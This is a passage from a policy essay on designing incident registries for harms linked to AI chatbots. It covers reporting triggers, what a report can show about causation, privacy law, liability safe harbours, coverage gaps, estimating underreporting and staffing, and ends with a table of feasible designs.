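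OpenAI already samples its users for other purposes. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sampled 0.1% of the accounts opened over about six months and used a classifier to sort their messages into 53 categories. It excluded banned users and those under 18. A safety sample would have to include both groups, since Adam Raine was 16 and OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

If everything had to be reported, a registry could receive more reports than it can handle. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests extending Article 73 of the EU's AI Act to all types of incidents, with triggers such as "any unwanted harm to legal rights". Including near misses would add more reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.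 For the 5,400 cases above, that would mean up to about 1.6 million near misses a year.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, therefore wants narrow definitions for formal reports and considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses. Developers have an obvious interest in a short list of reportable incidents, but the numbers support the Forum's position on ordinary near misses, though not on rare, serious warnings such as those OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes escalating a risk before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. A law could use these criteria to identify the warnings that developers must report, and leave other near misses to voluntary channels.

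### What can a report establish about the cause?

After a user's suicide, the company can see the conversations and which version of the model replied, but it learns of the user's illness, debts or family quarrels only if the conversations mention them. After an attack, the police may be able to establish whether the attacker's plan was older than the conversations and whether the attacker used the chatbot's advice. In both cases, no one can observe what the person would have done without the chatbot.

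A registry could therefore record many deaths that the chatbot did not cause. On the assumption above, about 108,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, and some of them would have discussed it with the chatbot. An official list of such deaths could mislead the public and damage a company that had done nothing wrong.

Better data would not settle individual cases either. Suppose 12 in a million users of one version of a chatbot die by suicide, compared with 10 in a million similar users of another version. The first version would account for two of every 12 deaths among its users, but investigators might not be able to tell from the transcripts which two. The difference would give a regulator good grounds to demand a change to the product, but each family would still struggle to prove its own case.

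A company can still file a useful report. Sidhu and colleagues write that the European Commission's template for serious incidents has questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, but leaves the root cause for the final report. They describe the OECD's form as more demanding because it calls for detailed causal categories from the start. The Commission's approach is better for chatbots. The first report should record what is known, and an investigator with access to medical or police records can assess the cause later.

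The AI Incident Database's standard, that an AI system was "implicated" in the harm, is less suitable as a legal trigger for reporting. The database's editors can judge provisionally what would have happened without the system and revise that judgment when new facts appear. A company that could be fined for not reporting and sued if it does would tend to make the same judgment in its own favour.

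The car industry shows how a mandatory registry could go wrong. Wei and Heim report that when the US road safety regulator's rules on defect records were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One carmaker later voluntarily recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

The trigger should instead depend on facts that a company can check. For example, a company could have to report when it learns that a user has died by suicide, suffered a serious injury or seriously harmed someone else, and at least one of the following is true:

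- Someone alleges, to the company or in public, that the chatbot contributed.
- The user had discussed the act, or the relevant medical treatment, with the chatbot.
- The company had flagged or banned the user over a related danger.

Adam Raine's death would have met this test once his parents sued, at the latest. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would have met it as soon as OpenAI connected the attacker's name with the banned account. In both cases, OpenAI could have reported without admitting fault. The registry would need to label such entries as possible links, and it should not count them in its public totals as deaths caused by chatbots.

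### Can companies keep and share the conversations?

A suicidal person's conversations with a chatbot may reveal more than a medical file. They can also describe relatives, friends and doctors who never agreed to appear in any records. A person who survived may want nobody to know what happened.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. A company needs a specific legal ground to process it, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. Users can also demand that a company erase their data, unless the law requires the company to keep it. A registry law could therefore allow preservation if it specified what to keep, for how long and who may see it. An informal request from a regulator would be a much weaker basis. The GDPR does not protect data about the dead, but EU countries can have their own rules.

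The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, also requires companies to report data breaches to a named authority within 72 hours and sets fines for those that don't (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it does not normally cover what people type into a consumer chatbot. A hospital that treats a chatbot user must follow HIPAA, but it may report to a public health authority that is legally authorised to collect such information. A registry at a health agency would fit that exception better than one at a technology agency such as NIST. Hospitals might need the patient's consent to report to a technology agency.

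Even where sharing is legal, a registry shouldn't collect more than it needs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, recommends using categories broad enough to each contain enough reports, instead of narrative text. The amount of detail would depend on whether a report is for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce the fault or for a court.

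The description "a 16-year-old boy in a named town who died on 11 April" identifies a person to anyone who reads the local news, but "a user under 18, North America, second quarter" probably doesn't if there are enough similar cases. In a small country there may never be enough, and the registry might have to combine several years of figures before publishing them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names is not enough, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data that a company has pseudonymised or aggregated.

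Engineers at other companies can't test for a fault if the registry records only a broad category, such as "harmful medical advice". An investigator could solve this by writing new test questions that trigger the error without using any of the patient's words. The company would keep the original conversations secure, and the registry would request them only when it opened an investigation. California's SB 53 already has a similar restriction. According to the copy published by Counsel Stack, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about developers' internal use of their models.

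### Would honest reports invite lawsuits?

McGregor argues that companies fear liability because recording an AI incident means writing down a harm, which someone suing for damages also has to prove. A court can order a company to hand over its records. Hoefer similarly argues that candid reports may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat.

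A reporting duty could make companies' records worse. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately document less if they fear that opponents in a lawsuit will use what they write.

The Future Society replies that such records can also show a company acted reasonably. That is true only for companies that fix their faults promptly, and a company can't tell in advance whether its records will help or hurt it.

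McGregor gave Bloomberg Government a different reason for careful companies to support a registry. Without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one.

McGregor proposes that companies have their lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements. After the invented pharmacy chatbot Tansy doubled a painkiller dose, for example, the lawyers might tell the engineers to check 500 dosage questions after every update, without saying who was hurt. That could make Tansy safer without adding to the company's liability, but it wouldn't inform the injured customers, the regulator or any other pharmacy.

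Legislators could instead offer a safe harbour to companies that report in good faith. The protection can be narrow, so that nobody may use the report itself in court, or broad, so that a company that reports on time doesn't have to compensate anyone. A broad safe harbour would encourage more reports, but victims would have to bear their own losses.

Even a narrow rule keeping incident reports out of court would prevent some injured people from recovering their losses. Suppose Tansy's advice injures 100 customers, who lose €50,000 each, and the pharmacy chain's report shows that staff knew about the error for three days. With the report, 60 customers can prove their claims, but only 40 can without it, because finding the same facts in emails takes money and time. Keeping the report out of court would cost the other 20 customers €1 million in total. If the report also helped other pharmacies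 prevent 50 similar injuries, it would spare their customers €2.5 million in losses, but those 20 people would still not be compensated.

Near misses are much simpler to handle because there are no victims to compensate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose them. Legislators should begin with these cases. For incidents that cause harm, they should protect the report but not the underlying facts or logs, and only if the company files it on time. An industry-funded program could compensate victims who lose evidence because of this protection.

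IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends liability protection, but it also describes an incentive other than a safe harbour. Developers would pay a deposit in advance and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith, and victims would lose nothing. Aviation also suggests that a reporting duty and trust can coexist. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the EU collects both mandatory and voluntary aviation reports, requires identifying details to be removed, and takes a non-punitive approach to people who report. However, these measures protect individual pilots and engineers more than their employers.

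Wei and Heim note that manufacturers facing lawsuits have also used confidential settlements and broad court orders to hide product defects from the public. If a company had to report a death when the family first complained, the registry would have a record of it even if a later settlement barred both sides from discussing the case.

### Which companies and models would be missing?

A law that applies only to the largest developers would be easy to enforce but would miss many products. Collecting reports from the whole supply chain, as Matias and Zhang propose, would cover some of them. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can keep logs and report incidents, and a cloud host can report incidents if its customers complain to it. But someone who runs the model at home has no company to notify, and someone who uses it to commit a crime will not file a report.

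The burden on small companies, which is the usual objection to including them, would come mostly from setup and record-keeping rather than from writing reports. If a companion app had 20,000 users, about two would die by suicide each year at the world average rate, even if the app were harmless, and the company would probably not hear about either death. It would therefore write very few reports. But it would have to set up a complaints address, keep logs for long enough and record which model produced each reply. A free reporting form and a duty on developers to label their model versions would help with most of this.

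It is harder to make foreign companies report. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Many other countries have less existing law to base a registry on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts 45 relevant provisions in Australia and 44 in the UK, but only two in each country cover reporting serious incidents. In Israel, three of the eight provisions do. A national law can require foreign companies to report, but if a company has no staff or money in the country, the authorities may have to put pressure on app stores or payment firms instead.

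A registry can estimate how much it misses by comparing its records with another list. Suppose companies report 200 serious incidents in a year, an independent database finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The companies have therefore reported 20 of the database's 50 incidents, or 40%. If that share holds generally, the true total is:

200 × 50 ÷ 20 = 500

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But a news story could prompt both a company's report and a database entry, which would make the estimate too low. Both lists would also miss harms that nobody connected with a chatbot. Even so, 500 would be a better estimate than 200. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends public support for independent databases so that they can cross-check companies' reports, and comparing the two lists in this way is one method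 of doing so.

### Who would read the reports?

The governor's budget for 2026–27 gives California's Office of Emergency Services $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). Most of the money, $2.4 billion, is for grants and disaster funding. The agency's emergency management services have $271 million and 533 positions.

These figures suggest that money isn't the main obstacle. About 18% of ChatGPT's users were in the US in late 2025. If the same share of the 5,400 assumed cases happened there, a registry would receive about 970 reports a year from OpenAI and need around five people to read them. It would be harder to find staff who understand both language models and psychiatry well enough to judge the reports. Emergency agencies are used to wildfires and earthquakes, so few of their staff will have analysed six months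 of conversations with a chatbot.

New York's new office, DIGIT, will start receiving mandatory reports on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Office already receives some, and its enquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic show that it can demand more information. Neither office appears to have published how many staff it has for incident reports. Neither they nor California's authority appear to have published how many reports they have received. California's first summary is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028.

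*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses countries' arrangements, has separate criteria for whether an official reporting channel exists and whether the authorities have published records of specific incidents since 2024. A registry should also publish how many reports its staff have read, how long they took and how many led to a change in a product. These figures would help to distinguish a registry that acts on reports from one that only collects them. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach waited almost 36 hours in a public inbox, and a registry that receives 100 reports a week could easily develop a backlog of months.

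Adding more authorities would not necessarily help. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents in the US, spread across 22 agencies and sometimes overlapping. They consider the US Coast Guard's National Response Center a better model. It accepts reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point and passes them to the right agency. They also warn that a regulator may avoid looking for incidents that reflect badly on its own work, which is a reason to have a separate body run the registry.

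### Which designs are feasible?

The table sorts the main designs and tasks into three groups. The first group is feasible now, since it needs only powers, definitions and data that authorities or companies already have. The second needs a new law or a common standard. The third would be infeasible even with generous funding and full compliance.

| Design or task | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
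| Published totals of the reports received under current laws | Now | The authorities have the reports, and a total need not identify anyone |
| Voluntary quarterly statistics from the largest companies | Now | They already classify conversations and sample users |
| A voluntary channel for users, doctors and employees | Now | The OECD's form exists, and the channel mainly needs money and publicity |
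| A US duty to report deaths and serious injuries | New law | Current US laws leave out most such cases, but the crash reporting order offers a model |
| Rates of harm that are comparable between companies | New standards | Companies would need the same definitions and measure of use, with outside checks |
| Reports from small deployers and cloud hosts | New law and standards | Somebody must be responsible for each report, and products must record the model's version |
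| Protected reports of near misses | New law | Companies can't limit the use of their reports in court by themselves |
| A complete count of harm | Never | People can't report harm that they don't notice or don't connect with a chatbot |
| A ruling on whether a chatbot caused a particular death | Never from a report alone | It can't show what the person would have done otherwise |
| Incidents on privately run copies of open-weight models | Never, beyond a few cases | No company sees them, and the user may be the offender |
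| Rescuing a user who is in danger tonight | Never | The report arrives after the event, so the company or a crisis service has to act |

The EU could move faster than the US on reporting deaths, because Article 55 probably covers them already. The AI Office could say in its guidance that a credible allegation and a matching conversation are enough for a first report. Companies could still dispute that reading in court, but they could no longer say they didn't know what the regulator expected.
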